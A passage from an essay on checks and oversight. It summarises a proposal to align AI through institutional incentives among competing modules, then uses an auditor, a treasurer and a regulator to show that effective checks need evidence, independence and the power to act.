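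*Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) proposes building incentives into the structure of an AI system. Its modules would compete for computing resources under rules that make good behaviour the most advantageous option for each of them. Chai calls the analogy with political economy "exact", which is a much bolder claim than Karpowicz makes for his comparison with Gödel. Justifying it would require showing that the modules respond to incentives as people in a market do. Chai's practical aim is more modest, because Chai accepts that no institution guarantees good behaviour and argues only that a good one can penalise bad behaviour and make it detectable and correctable.

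### What a check from below needs

All these checks depend on evidence, independence and the power to act. The evidence has to distinguish good conduct from bad. Cheung had control samples with known values, and Ann knows whether she took the money, but an auditor who sees only the board's summary of its spending may have no such evidence. Evidence can also mislead, and Karpowicz notes that an answer can be false even when a checker confirms that it stays within the evidence.

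Independence means that the checker does not share the superior's mistakes or depend on the superior's goodwill. An auditor who learned accounting from the treasurer may overlook the same errors the treasurer does. If the board renews the auditor's contract every year, the auditor may notice errors and say nothing. The charity could deal with this second problem by letting its members appoint the auditor for a fixed term, but an auditor trained by the treasurer would still be prone to the same oversights.

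Finally, somebody has to be able to act on what the checker finds. Cheung could not close the laboratory, but the regulator could. If the charity's auditor can report only to the board, the treasurer may be able to suppress a correct report about their own conduct. A rule that also sends the report to the members and lets them dismiss the treasurer would allow them to act on it.
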